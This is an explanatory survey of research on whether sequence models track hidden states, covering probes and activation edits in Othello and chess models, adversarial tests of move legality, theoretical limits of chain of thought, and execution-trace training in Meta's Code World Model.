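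A model with only one layer and one attention head predicted legal Othello moves about 95 percent of the time. Linear probes could read much of the board from one-layer models, but editing that information did not change the predictions in the expected way. A model with four layers and one head did use its board representation to predict moves.

Even the full OthelloGPT doesn't always need the complete board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the probes had all 64 squares right and the first at which the model's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, the predictions were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. It still happened when they required the probes to get only 90 percent of the squares right, or only the squares that made the moves legal. Late in the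 game, few squares are empty and most of them tend to be legal moves, so a simpler rule may often be enough.

However, the model still uses its board representation at this point. On positions after move 30, vector edits reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several circuits for predicting moves, or that early layers produce a quick prediction which later layers refine using the board.

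### Neurons that act as local rules

The corrections between layers seem to come largely from MLP neurons that respond to small patterns on the board. Singh and colleagues describe one such neuron, which earlier researchers had traced in layer 1 (counting from 0). It marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if someone has just played A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied.

This rule is right when the new disc on A4 traps B4 and C4 against a disc on D4. All of these discs then belong to the player who has just moved, who is now the opponent. But A4 may have been legal because it trapped discs along a different line. B4 and C4 then keep their owners, and the rule can be wrong, so other parts of the model have to outweigh it. Each such neuron is a rule of thumb, and the model needs many of them together to represent the board accurately.

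Singh and colleagues searched for such neurons automatically by training a decision tree to predict each neuron's activity from the state of each square, the latest move and the discs that the move flipped. Each tree was at most four yes-or-no questions deep. Each path that ends in high activity gives a readable rule, such as "this square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is yours and the one after that is mine", which makes the empty square a legal move.

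In layer 5, decision trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45 percent). Rule-like neurons were most common in layers 5 and 6, where the model computes which moves are legal. The earlier layers, which compute the board state, were harder to describe with such rules.

A decision tree can fit a neuron well even if the neuron has little effect on the model's predictions, so the experimenters replaced the rule-like neurons in whole layers with the outputs of the trees fitted to them. The predictions stayed accurate. Deleting the same neurons or fixing them at their average activity sharply reduced accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6. The simple rules therefore preserve most of what these neurons contribute.

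In a finer test, Singh and colleagues checked whether each neuron affects the pattern that its rule describes. A square can be a legal move because of a diagonal, a row or a column. For each square, they disabled the neurons for one pattern, then compared the effect in positions where that pattern made the move legal with the effect in positions where a different pattern did. They found weaker effects near the centre of the board, so the results below cover the 48 squares outside the middle 4-by-4 area.

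| Effect on the legal move | Disabled pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The neurons clearly affect their own patterns more than others. Yet in about two thirds of cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so the model must have other ways to recognise that the move is legal. Some may involve rules too long for a four-question tree. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Jim Maar on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one token to another, which do not fit the description of a local rule.

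### Does OthelloGPT have a world model?

Li and colleagues use "world model" to mean an understandable model of the process that produces the data, rather than a long list of surface correlations. OthelloGPT has an internal board that affects its predictions, which is good evidence for a world model in this sense. Others set a higher standard, asking whether the model treats the board consistently or can use it for something new.

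#### Do different routes to the same board count as the same?

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that predicting legal moves is, by itself, weak evidence that a model tracks the board. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, even after someone gets four in a row. If each column has 1,000 spaces, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the grid, chooses a legal move in more than 99 percent of possible states, because a column is rarely full.

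Two proposed tests look further ahead. In both, the model accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1 percent. The *compression* test takes two move sequences that reach the same board and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes two sequences that reach different boards and looks at continuations that are legal after the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts only after the first sequence. Precision is the share of continuations the model accepts only after the first sequence that are in fact legal only then.

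| Model | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on random games, which Nanda and colleagues studied, passes almost perfectly. To test it on unfamiliar play, the experimenters gave each of its moves a 10 percent chance of being replaced with a random legal one. It still completed 97 percent of games without an illegal move, compared with 5 percent for the championship model.

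The championship model's score of zero on compression probably understates how well it represents the board. The model was trained to predict strong players' moves, so it can be right to give a legal but foolish move a probability below 1 percent. The order of the moves may also reflect the players' style, so two games that reach the same board could reasonably lead to different predictions. The model's failure after random moves is harder to explain this way, because that test requires only legal moves. That failure could still come from the much smaller number of training games, as well as from their being championship games.

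Li and colleagues had already reported a clear gap between the two models, although Vafa and colleagues (2024) say that earlier tests had shown them performing similarly. In Li and colleagues' results, the probe errors were 9.4 and 1.7 percent, and the models predicted illegal moves 5.17 and 0.01 percent of the time. The tests by Vafa and colleagues mainly show how much that gap matters over a longer stretch of play.

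#### Does new learning build on the board?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ask what a trained model does with a new task. They assign 0 or 1 at random to each board, fine-tune the model on 100 examples and look at its predictions for other move sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. If the model learns in terms of boards, it should give the same answer to two sequences that reach the same board, while its answers for different boards should often differ. With $\hat m_D$ for the model fine-tuned on dataset $D$ and $\phi(x)$ for the board that sequence $x$ reaches, the two measures are

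$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

They rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

A 12-layer transformer trained on Othello games predicted legal moves 99.9 percent of the time. It scored 0.70 for treating move sequences that lead to the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Pretraining on Othello apparently did not help the model group sequences by board, and it made the model worse at telling different boards apart.

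Vafa and colleagues (2025) found that the model was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same legal moves. The separation score was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for other pairs. The researchers also fine-tuned pretrained models to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of moves. The researchers conclude that the models recover enough of the board to find the legal moves and rely on heuristics beyond that.

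The random labels make this test demanding because similar boards can have different labels. OthelloGPT encodes each square separately, so two boards that differ in a few squares have similar activations. A model fine-tuned on only 100 examples will tend to give them the same answer, even if it represents both perfectly. This could lower the separation score, and it might also explain some of the confusion between boards with the same legal moves, if those boards are alike in other ways too. It does not explain why two sequences of moves that lead to the same board get different answers. For that to happen, the activations must also carry information about the order of the moves.

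Pretraining also helped the same transformer on tasks with a more natural connection to the board. It raised accuracy from 75.4 to 95.6 percent at judging which colour had more discs, and from 85.5 to 96.5 percent at judging whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half. So the model can use the board, or something close to it, for new tasks, but a small set of arbitrary labels does not lead it to do so.

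#### Can a patchwork of rules be a world model?

To support their view, Vafa and colleagues (2025) also cite evidence that OthelloGPT computes with a "bag of heuristics". But how a model computes the board is a separate question from whether it has one. Many imperfect local rules can together produce a board that is right on more than 99 percent of squares, and the editing experiments show that later layers use that board. Without this shared board, it would be hard to explain why changing a single disc produces the right legal moves for a position that no game can reach.

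A patchwork is also roughly what this architecture should produce. An ordinary program can loop over the squares and apply the same flipping rule in each direction. A transformer with eight layers has to do most of these checks at once, and it has to learn during training which squares are neighbours. The ordinary program would also look like a mass of small local rules if it were unrolled into a circuit that ran every check in parallel. The stored board may be more orderly than the rules that produce it. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that a collection of separate probes doesn't account for squares and colours being distinct concepts, and looks for the structure that the probes' directions share.

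*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) defines understanding in a way that allows for such cases. On this account, a system understands a property of its subject if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, corresponds to the subject in a stable way and supports reliable predictions. Understanding comes in degrees, and Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often have a "fractured" kind, made up of pieces that work locally but aren't unified by a few principles. A table of memorised games would have almost no understanding of Othello. OthelloGPT has much more, though less than a program that applies one flipping rule to every line on the board.

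## Board states in chess models and whether they drive the moves

Chess and Othello are both played on 64 squares, but chess has more to track. Each chess square is empty or holds one of 12 pieces (six types in two colours), so a probe has to distinguish 13 labels instead of three. Othello discs stay where they are placed and only change colour, while chess pieces move and are removed when captured.

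The move list leaves out much of the board state. In UCI notation, a format that chess programs use, a move is just a start square and an end square. After g1f3, f3e5 and e5c6, a model has to trace back through e5 and f3 to g1, where a white knight began the game, to identify the piece on c6. A program that sets q to b and then z to q creates the same kind of chain. Standard notation names the piece, as in Nf3, but usually not the square it came from.

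Other facts are not visible on the board. A player may castle, moving the king and a rook together, only if neither piece has moved before. The game 1. Nf3 Nf6 2. Rg1 Rg8 3. Rh1 Rh8 4. Ng1 Ng8 puts every piece back where it started, but neither player can castle on the king's side any longer. A pawn that has just advanced two squares may also be open to a special capture, called *en passant*, on the next move only.

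### Using the notation as a probe

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained transformers from scratch on games in UCI notation and tested them without training any probes. Given a game followed by "f1", the model predicts where the piece on f1 will move. Suppose White has a bishop on f1 and a pawn on g2. A prediction of "g1" would suggest that the model is tracking the wrong piece on f1, and "g2" that it has failed to track the pawn.

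Answering that question requires knowing the rules and some strategy as well as the board. To test only whether the model knows where a piece stands, the experimenters put the letter of the moving piece in front of a random share of the training moves. At test time they leave these letters out of the game and add an "N" at the end, which prompts the model to give the square of a knight that can move.

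The test positions came 51 to 100 moves into games that were not in the training data. The results below are for the piece, or type of piece, that the player actually moved next:

| Training games | Square holds a movable piece of the named type | End square is legal |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 91.3% | 74.0% |
| 50,000 | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| 200,000 | 100.0% | 97.7% |

For other pieces that could have moved, the model with the most training data predicted their current squares correctly 99.6 percent of the time, but predicted a legal end square only 91.9 percent of the time. It was trained on real games, in which players rarely make pointless moves, so this gap need not reflect errors in tracking the board.

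Adding the piece letters to the training data raised the share of legal end squares from 74.0 to 88.4 percent when the model trained on 15,000 games, but made no clear difference with 200,000 games.

In principle, a model that tracks the current position does not need the earlier moves. But when Toshniwal and colleagues let each token attend only to the latest 50 tokens, about 25 moves, the share of legal end squares for the model trained on 50,000 games fell from 92.9 to 86.0 percent. This suggests the model normally uses older moves instead of relying only on a board state it carries forward.

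### Reading and editing the board

Activation probes reveal more of the board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers from scratch on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million. Both read standard chess notation one character at a time and learned only to predict the next character.

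The larger model made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time and scored 64 percent against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, which is rated roughly 1300. Memorised games can't explain this, because in a sample of 100 of the model's games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

Linear probes classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly in the larger model and 99.1 percent in the smaller one, compared with about 75 percent in untrained copies. As in Othello, the labels were relative to the player about to move. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 6 of 8 in the smaller model and did not reach a similar level until layer 12 in the larger one.

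Karvonen then tested whether the models use this board by picking a piece that the model was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2, and subtracting the probe's "my pawn on c2" direction from the residual stream at several layers. The input move list stayed the same. If the model uses the board, its next moves should be legal for a position without that pawn. The table covers 5,000 positions, with five sampled moves in each.

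| Model | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece gone |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

An edit that only discouraged the model from moving the pawn would also raise the right-hand figures, but it would not make the model move another piece onto or through c2, which is legal only if the pawn is gone. The edited 16-layer model's moves were legal more often on the altered board than on the real one, so at least 6.6 percent of them must have been legal only on the altered board. This is good evidence that the model treated the square as empty. However, the edit also blurred the model's representation of other pawns.

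#### Player skill

Player skill is another hidden fact that helps predict the next move in human games. Linear probes on the larger model distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent on an untrained copy.

To change the model's playing strength, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones, and added the difference to the model's activations. In normal games against Stockfish, this raised the larger model's score only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent. Subtracting the difference instead lowered the score to 11.9 percent.

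The effect was much larger in games that began with 20 random moves, where the score rose from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. The skill probe classified 99.4 percent of these games as played by weak players, so the model had apparently been playing badly because it was predicting a weak player's moves. Weak play after an odd opening therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost track of the board.

### Soundness and an opponent that looks for mistakes

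A model can play legally in nearly every test position and still have gaps that ordinary games seldom reach. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, set a stricter standard. Let $W(s)$ be the set of legal moves after a game $s$, and $m(s)$ the move the model chooses. The model is *sound* if

$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every valid game } s \text{ that is not over}$$

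A single counterexample disproves soundness. The definition does not require the model to consider every legal move, because theory shows that no method can learn even quite simple rule systems exactly from examples alone.

They trained 24 transformers with 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six datasets and four training methods. Three datasets contained random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million), and three contained games by people or chess engines (500,000, 8 million and 16 million). The training methods were:

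- predicting the next token;
- predicting an even spread over all the legal options, which teaches the rules more directly;
- each of these combined with predicting the board through a linear probe on the last layer.

The models trained on the three largest datasets made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time on unseen games. Each model then played Black from 1,000 positions, ten moves into games from its own training data. White always played legally but tried to provoke an illegal reply. The strongest opponent looked one move ahead. If $M(y \mid sx)$ is the probability that the model answers $x$ with $y$, this opponent chose the legal move $x$ that maximised

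$$\max_{y \notin W(sx)} M(y \mid sx)$$

It therefore played whichever move made some illegal reply most likely.

The table shows how often each opponent succeeded against two models trained to predict the next token, one on 10 million random games and the other on 16 million human games. Games in the last column began with 60 random legal moves.

| How White chooses a move | Random-game model | Human-game model | Human-game model after 60 random moves |
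|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an illegal reply most likely | 97% | 38–39% | 86% |
| At random | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| Makes the probed board most wrong | 54% | 6% | 25% |
| Takes the move the model finds least likely | 52% | 7% | 37% |
| Takes the legal move the model finds most likely | 17% | 29% | 35% |

The model trained on random games made legal moves 99.86 percent of the time on ordinary tests. If its errors were independent, it would make an illegal move in about 10 percent of games with 75 replies. The 97 percent failure rate therefore comes mostly from positions that the opponent steered it into.

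About half of that figure comes from predicting that the game is over when it is not, which also counts as a failure. These predictions account for 50.2 percentage points, compared with 44.5 for illegal moves. They are still errors about the rules, because the random training games ended only by checkmate, stalemate or an automatic draw.

The model trained on human games seemed much less prone to illegal moves until random openings took it away from the positions common in human play. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it otherwise tends towards familiar positions because it predicts good moves as well as legal ones.

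No model was sound. More data reliably helped, and training on all the legal options usually made models last longer before failing. But many models, especially those trained this way on large datasets, broke down suddenly once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in training. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that such models lack an abstract board that works at any length. The breakdown may have a simpler cause. The GPT-2 design learns a separate vector for each token position, and training never used the vectors for later positions, which could disrupt a model however well it represents the board.

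Some illegal moves clearly show that the model has the wrong board, such as moving a piece from an empty square or moving the opponent's piece. But the most common errors were ones a model could make even if it had every piece in the right place, such as moving a piece that could not legally move because of a check, or moving the king next to the other king.

### Does the probed board drive the moves?

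Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that in most of their models the board found by a probe plays no causal role in predicting the next token. This seems to contradict Karvonen's edits. Their case has four parts, all based on linear probes that read the last layer:

- **Misleading the probe does little harm.** The opponent that tried to make the probed board wrong did increase the probe's errors, but it beat the random-game model less often than random moves did.
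- **Training on the board brings little gain.** Adding the board to the training of the random-game model raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5 to 100.0 percent. The strongest opponent's success rate stayed at about 97 percent.
- **The gradients are nearly orthogonal.** At the last layer, they computed which small change in the activations would most affect the probe's error, and which would most affect the next-token error. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated, averaged between 0 and 0.034 across the 24 models.
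- **The probed board often rules out the illegal move.** When the probe-misleading opponent drew an illegal move from the random-game model, that move was legal on the probed board only 14 percent of the time.

The choice of layer matters a lot here. The last layer's activations go straight to the output, so no later layer can work out legal moves from a board stored there. A board that influenced the move in the middle layers might still be readable in the last one, after the model has finished using it.

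Karvonen's results show this pattern. With no edit, 41.0 percent of the 8-layer model's moves were legal on the altered board. The table shows how that share changed when Karvonen edited a single layer.

| Layer edited | Legal on the altered board | Change from no edit, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
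| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

Editing the last layer had almost no effect, while the same kind of edit at the fifth layer worked nearly as well as editing several layers. Edits to the last layers of an Othello model also had no effect, although probes could decode the board from those layers.

A last-layer probe therefore can't show what earlier layers used. We would expect nearly orthogonal gradients at that layer whether or not the board had influenced the move. The weak effect of training on the board has a similar explanation, because a last-layer probe rewards the model for representing the board by the end, even if that is too late to help choose a move.

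The probes also differed in how they labelled pieces. Balogh and Jelasity used "white" and "black", and their probe of the finished random-game model got about 2.9 of the 64 squares wrong on average. Karvonen's best probe used "mine" and "yours" and got about 0.3 wrong. The training and test games differed too, so the labels may not fully explain the gap. Still, misleading a less accurate probe is a weaker test of the board that the model itself uses.

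The illegal moves that the probed board rules out are harder to dismiss, because the model made them even though information that should have prevented them was present by the last layer. The model may have completed that part of the board too late to use it, or it may have had the right board in time and misapplied a rule about check. In either case, it did not reliably turn its board into legal moves.

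Karvonen's edits are the better evidence on whether the internal board has any causal role, because they changed it at layers where it could still affect the output. But Karvonen tested positions in which the unedited models almost never made an illegal move, while Balogh and Jelasity searched for positions where models fail. A model could use its board, with help from rules of thumb, in familiar positions and still go wrong when the two conflict. Editing the middle layers of the 24 models in the positions where they fail would test this directly.

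### Predicting the exact position after every move

*CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) measures how accurately networks track a chess position when that is all they are trained to do, which the earlier experiments don't show. Walker and Lyons trained the networks on 10 million Lichess games to predict 75 labels after every move: 64 for the squares and 11 for everything else, including whose turn it is, castling rights, en passant and two move counters. The main score counts a position as correct only if all 75 labels are right.

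The experiments compared a transformer with three recurrent designs, SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. All three can update their memory in the richer ways that state tracking seems to require. The tests used human games and random legal games cut to the same lengths, about 69 moves on average. The recurrent columns give the range across the three designs.

| Layers and parameters | Transformer, human games | Recurrent, human games | Transformer, random games | Recurrent, random games |
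|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, about 3 million | 26.7% | 41.2–52.0% | 12.4% | 19.4–26.5% |
| 2 layers, about 8 million | 74.4% | 96.6–99.1% | 39.1% | 74.7–88.4% |
| 4 layers, 17–21 million | 99.86% | 99.85–99.94% | 92.5% | 94.4–98.1% |
| 6 layers, 35–43 million | 99.96% | 99.95–99.99% | 97.4% | 96.6–99.0% |

The transformer does far worse than the other designs with one or two layers, as we would expect if it needs depth to follow a piece through a chain of moves. By six layers it beats SLiCE on random games, though not the other two designs. The deeper networks are also wider, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

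Most of the remaining differences don't show up in human games, which share common patterns that random games break. Overlap between the test and training data doesn't explain this, since the six-layer networks still scored at least 99.9 percent on positions that never occurred in training. Every kind of move in the random games also appeared in training, so the networks failed on unfamiliar combinations of moves, not on new symbols.

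Walker and Lyons also tested simpler versions of the recurrent designs. On random games of matched length, Mamba-3 beat the older Mamba-2, whose updates are more restricted, at every size, by 3.2 to 13.2 percentage points. Allowing negative eigenvalues, which a network needs in order to swap two states, helped Gated DeltaNet at the three smaller sizes but made it very slightly worse at the largest.

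Random games that aren't cut short last about 328 moves on average, far longer than most human games. The largest transformer got 72.9 percent of positions in these games exactly right, compared with 81.1 percent for Mamba-3 and 61.2 percent for Gated DeltaNet. After 400 moves, the transformer almost never got a whole position right, though it still got 96 percent of the labels right, with about three wrong per position. After 500 moves, no design got any position exactly right. Since this includes the recurrent designs, the failure probably reflects the game lengths seen in training more than the transformer's theoretical limit.

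On the uncut games, the largest networks correctly identified castling rights, en passant and the side to move in 97.5 to 99.9 percent of positions, compared with 81 to 92 percent for the full set of squares. Late in a long game both players have usually lost the right to castle, which makes the castling labels easy to predict. Gated DeltaNet lost most of its points on the move counters.

During training, these networks received the correct position after every move. Their scores show what the designs can learn with this information, but not whether a model trained only on moves would learn to track the position.

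### Can general language models reconstruct a board?

A general language model's training data includes writing about chess but does not consist mainly of move lists. Researchers usually test such a model by having it convert a game into FEN, a one-line text code for a chess position. In *ChessGPT* (2023), the baseline models' answers scored below 10 percent for similarity to the correct code.

Comparing text in this way can mislead, because an answer that leaves out a king gets 63 of the 64 squares right but describes an impossible position. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, therefore judged each predicted position by the moves it allowed. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for the position after 5 to 50 moves of real games. They then played four random legal moves from the predicted position and checked whether the same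 moves were legal from the true one.

After 5 moves, about 60 percent of these four-move continuations were legal from the true position, but after 50 moves only 1.5 percent were. The test magnifies errors because all four moves have to be legal. If each move had the same chance of being legal, those figures would correspond to about 88 and 35 percent per move. Random positions scored under 0.1 percent, so GPT-4o clearly retained some information about the position.

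Harang and colleagues note that failing to write the position correctly doesn't prove that the model lacks it, because the result depends on the prompt and the format. They also did not test whether reasoning first would help. GPT-4o is far behind the strongest models of late 2026, so its scores don't show how well those models would do. Walker and Lyons cite a similar benchmark, Aidan Cooper's *PGN2FEN* (2025), which requires the exact final position.

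*LLM Chess* (2025) had general-purpose language models play chess. Many struggled to finish a game or win consistently against a weak opponent, and reasoning models did clearly better than the rest. Playing also requires strategy and following instructions, so a poor result does not show that the model lost track of the board.

In *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, Modenbach (2026) trained 737 linear probes on the internal activations of two general models that were not trained specifically for chess. Each probe answered one yes-or-no question, such as whether the current player has a knight on f3. On random games balanced between yes and no answers, the probes' median accuracy was 96.6 percent for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 88.7 percent for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1.

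These probes may be detecting past moves rather than the current position. The games were in standard notation, so the text often contains "Nf3" if a knight is on f3, and a probe could score well by detecting that move. The important test cases are positions where the knight has since left f3, because "Nf3" is still in the text.

One model output that Modenbach prints fails in this way. The model lists the pieces before choosing a move, and puts White's knights on b7 and d6 and the bishops on b2 and e5. In the game, a single knight had moved from d6 to b7 and a single bishop from b2 to e5, so the list includes both the old and the new squares. It also includes two black pawns that White had already captured.

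## Writing the state out step by step

A model can also track a state by writing it down after each change. Researchers call the text a model writes before its answer a *chain of thought*. Take the eight swaps that turn ABCDE into CABDE. To answer at once, a model has to combine all eight within its layers. It can instead write out the order after each swap, producing BACDE, then BCADE, BCAED, ECABD and so on. To get the next entry, ECDBA, it needs only the last entry it wrote and the fifth swap, which exchanges positions 3 and 5.

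If $f(x)$ is the token that the model adds to a text $x$, and the dot means "followed by", the text grows like this:

$$f^0(x) = x, \qquad f^{k+1}(x) = f^k(x) \cdot f(f^k(x))$$

Every new token enters at the bottom layer, so the model can use all its layers again at each step and split one long computation into many short ones. But it has to produce the tokens one at a time, and any error it writes down becomes part of the input for later steps.

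### How many steps theory requires

Without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve the five-object permutation task at every length, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this limit changes when the model may write tokens before it answers, with the number of tokens depending on the input length $n$.

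| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| About $\log n$ | At most the problems that need only logarithmic memory. No concrete problem is known where this few steps help. |
| Proportional to $n$ | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including five-object permutations |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

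The last two rows follow from a comparison with a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer. Let $\mathsf{TIME}(t)$ be the problems that such a machine can solve in about $t$ steps, and $\mathsf{CoT}(t)$ those that a transformer can solve with $t$ written tokens. Then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored. The left side says that $t$ written tokens are enough to imitate $t$ steps of the machine.

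To imitate the machine, the transformer has to look up what it wrote at a particular earlier step. It can count by averaging over tokens, but an average turns a count of 3 into 3/10 at the tenth token and 3/20 at the twentieth. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by also storing 1 divided by the token's position. The vectors (3/10, 1/10) and (3/20, 1/20) point in the same direction, so scaling them to the same length makes them equal. A query for 3 then matches only a key for 3. This works much like a lookback, with a number as the address. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation step. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

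*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that a transformer that writes $T$ steps can perform about $T$ operations in sequence, each depending on the one before. More steps keep adding power. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that a transformer with about $n^{1.01}$ steps can solve problems that no transformer can solve with a number of steps proportional to $n$.

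#### Why the chain can't be much shorter

Tokens cost money and time, so it would be useful to write the state only occasionally. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved limits on this for models in which each attention head attends to a single token. Their main example is parity, where the model has to say whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A simple chain writes the parity so far after every digit, so the string 1011 gives 1, 1, 0, 1. They show that no chain can do better than this by more than a constant factor:

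1. Fix some of the input digits so that they capture the heads' attention. Each activation then depends on at most $c$ of the remaining digits, where $c$ does not grow with the length of the string.
2. Suppose that the chain is much shorter than the string. Fixing a few more digits for each written token then determines the whole chain, and therefore the answer.
3. Many digits are still free at this point. But flipping any one of them changes the parity, so the answer can't have been determined.

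A similar argument covers every yes-or-no task that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve. For each such task, a transformer of this kind either needs no chain or needs one that grows in proportion to the input's length, as it does for five-object permutations.

Real models can spread their attention over many tokens, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. At moderate lengths they can also do a lot of computation within their layers, as the models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained on 100 rearrangements showed. But when Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity for strings of up to 500 digits, the models succeeded only if the chain included at least about every third running parity. Chains of meaningless dots helped much less, even when they were much longer than the string.

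### Whether later steps use the written values

A model could write out correct intermediate values and then compute its answer some other way. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* by changing values partway through a chain of thought. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on long multiplication and on finding the best path through a grid of numbers.

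In one example, the model multiplies 8493 by 7 digit by digit. It first computes 3 × 7 = 21, writes 1 and carries 2. When the experimenters changed the written carry to 4, the model's answer changed from 59451 to 59471, which is what the method gives with a carry of 4. The model had used the written carry rather than recomputing 3 × 7.

This did not always happen. When one of the numbers was 1, the model often copied the other number as the result and ignored an altered carry. Shortcuts like this caused the most failed interventions in multiplication, so a value can appear in the chain without affecting what follows.

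The words around the values mattered little. Zhu and colleagues removed everything except numbers and symbols from the training chains, and the model did about as well. But when they merged neighbouring values on the grid task, so that each written step required up to three operations instead of one, accuracy on larger numbers fell almost to zero. The computation for each step still has to fit within the model's layers, which may also be why sparse parity chains fail.

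### A model trained on execution traces

Most chains of thought are loosely worded, and it is hard to tell what state they record. An execution trace is much stricter. Meta's Code World Model (CWM), an open model with 32 billion parameters, learned to write such traces during training. According to *CWM* (2025), the developers thought that a model trained only on source code learns what code looks like but not enough about what it does, so they ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables before every line. They also added traces from competition programs and the tests of real software projects.

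Here is the program with an overwritten variable, placed inside a function:

```
def f():
    x = 3
    y = x + 2
    x = 7
    return y
```

In simplified form, the trace looks like this, with the variables on the left and the line about to run on the right:

```
{}                     x = 3
{"x": 3}               y = x + 2
{"x": .., "y": 5}      x = 7
{"x": 7, "y": ..}      return y    -> 5
```

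Two dots mean that a value hasn't changed. The later assignment to x causes no confusion because the trace has already recorded y as 5. But to return y, the model must still look back past the dots to the last place where the trace gives its value.

Meta measured the benefit of this training on smaller models with 8 billion parameters. Adding traces to the data raised their accuracy from 44.6 to 73.9 percent on CruxEval-O, a benchmark in which models predict the output of short Python functions. It barely changed how often they fixed bugs in real software (18.6 percent without traces and 18.4 percent with them).

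#### Accuracy and cost

CWM can answer CruxEval-O questions in several ways. The table compares the final model with an earlier version from before reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for correct solutions.

| Method | Before reinforcement learning | Final model | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 67.8% | 66.6% | – |
| Jump to the return value in trace format | 59.1% | 58.1% | – |
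| Write the full trace | 87.3% | 88% | 497 |
| Reason in ordinary language | 83.3% | 94.0% | 1,164 |

Writing out the intermediate steps in either form raises the final model's score by more than 20 points. Ordinary reasoning scores 6 points higher than the trace but uses 2.3 times as many tokens.

Traces did better than reasoning before reinforcement learning, so the format alone can't explain why reasoning did better afterwards. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for solving coding and mathematics problems after reasoning in its own words, and did not train it to write better traces. Reasoning is also more flexible, since the model can summarise a repetitive loop or go back and check a result, while a trace has to record every line in order.

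### Where written traces fail

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, examined CWM's errors with a limit of 8,000 tokens per trace. CWM got 85.0 percent of CruxEval-O right. Rahmani also had it predict the outputs of programs from HumanEval, a set of coding problems, and it got 91.4 percent right.

#### Traces that are too long

The length of a trace depends on how many lines run, not on how many the program contains. On CruxEval, Meta found that a state took 11.7 tokens on average and a line of code 11.2. In a nested loop over every pair of positions in a 30-character text, the inner loop runs 465 times. If each round executes two lines, the trace needs about 21,000 tokens, while an interpreter would finish almost instantly.

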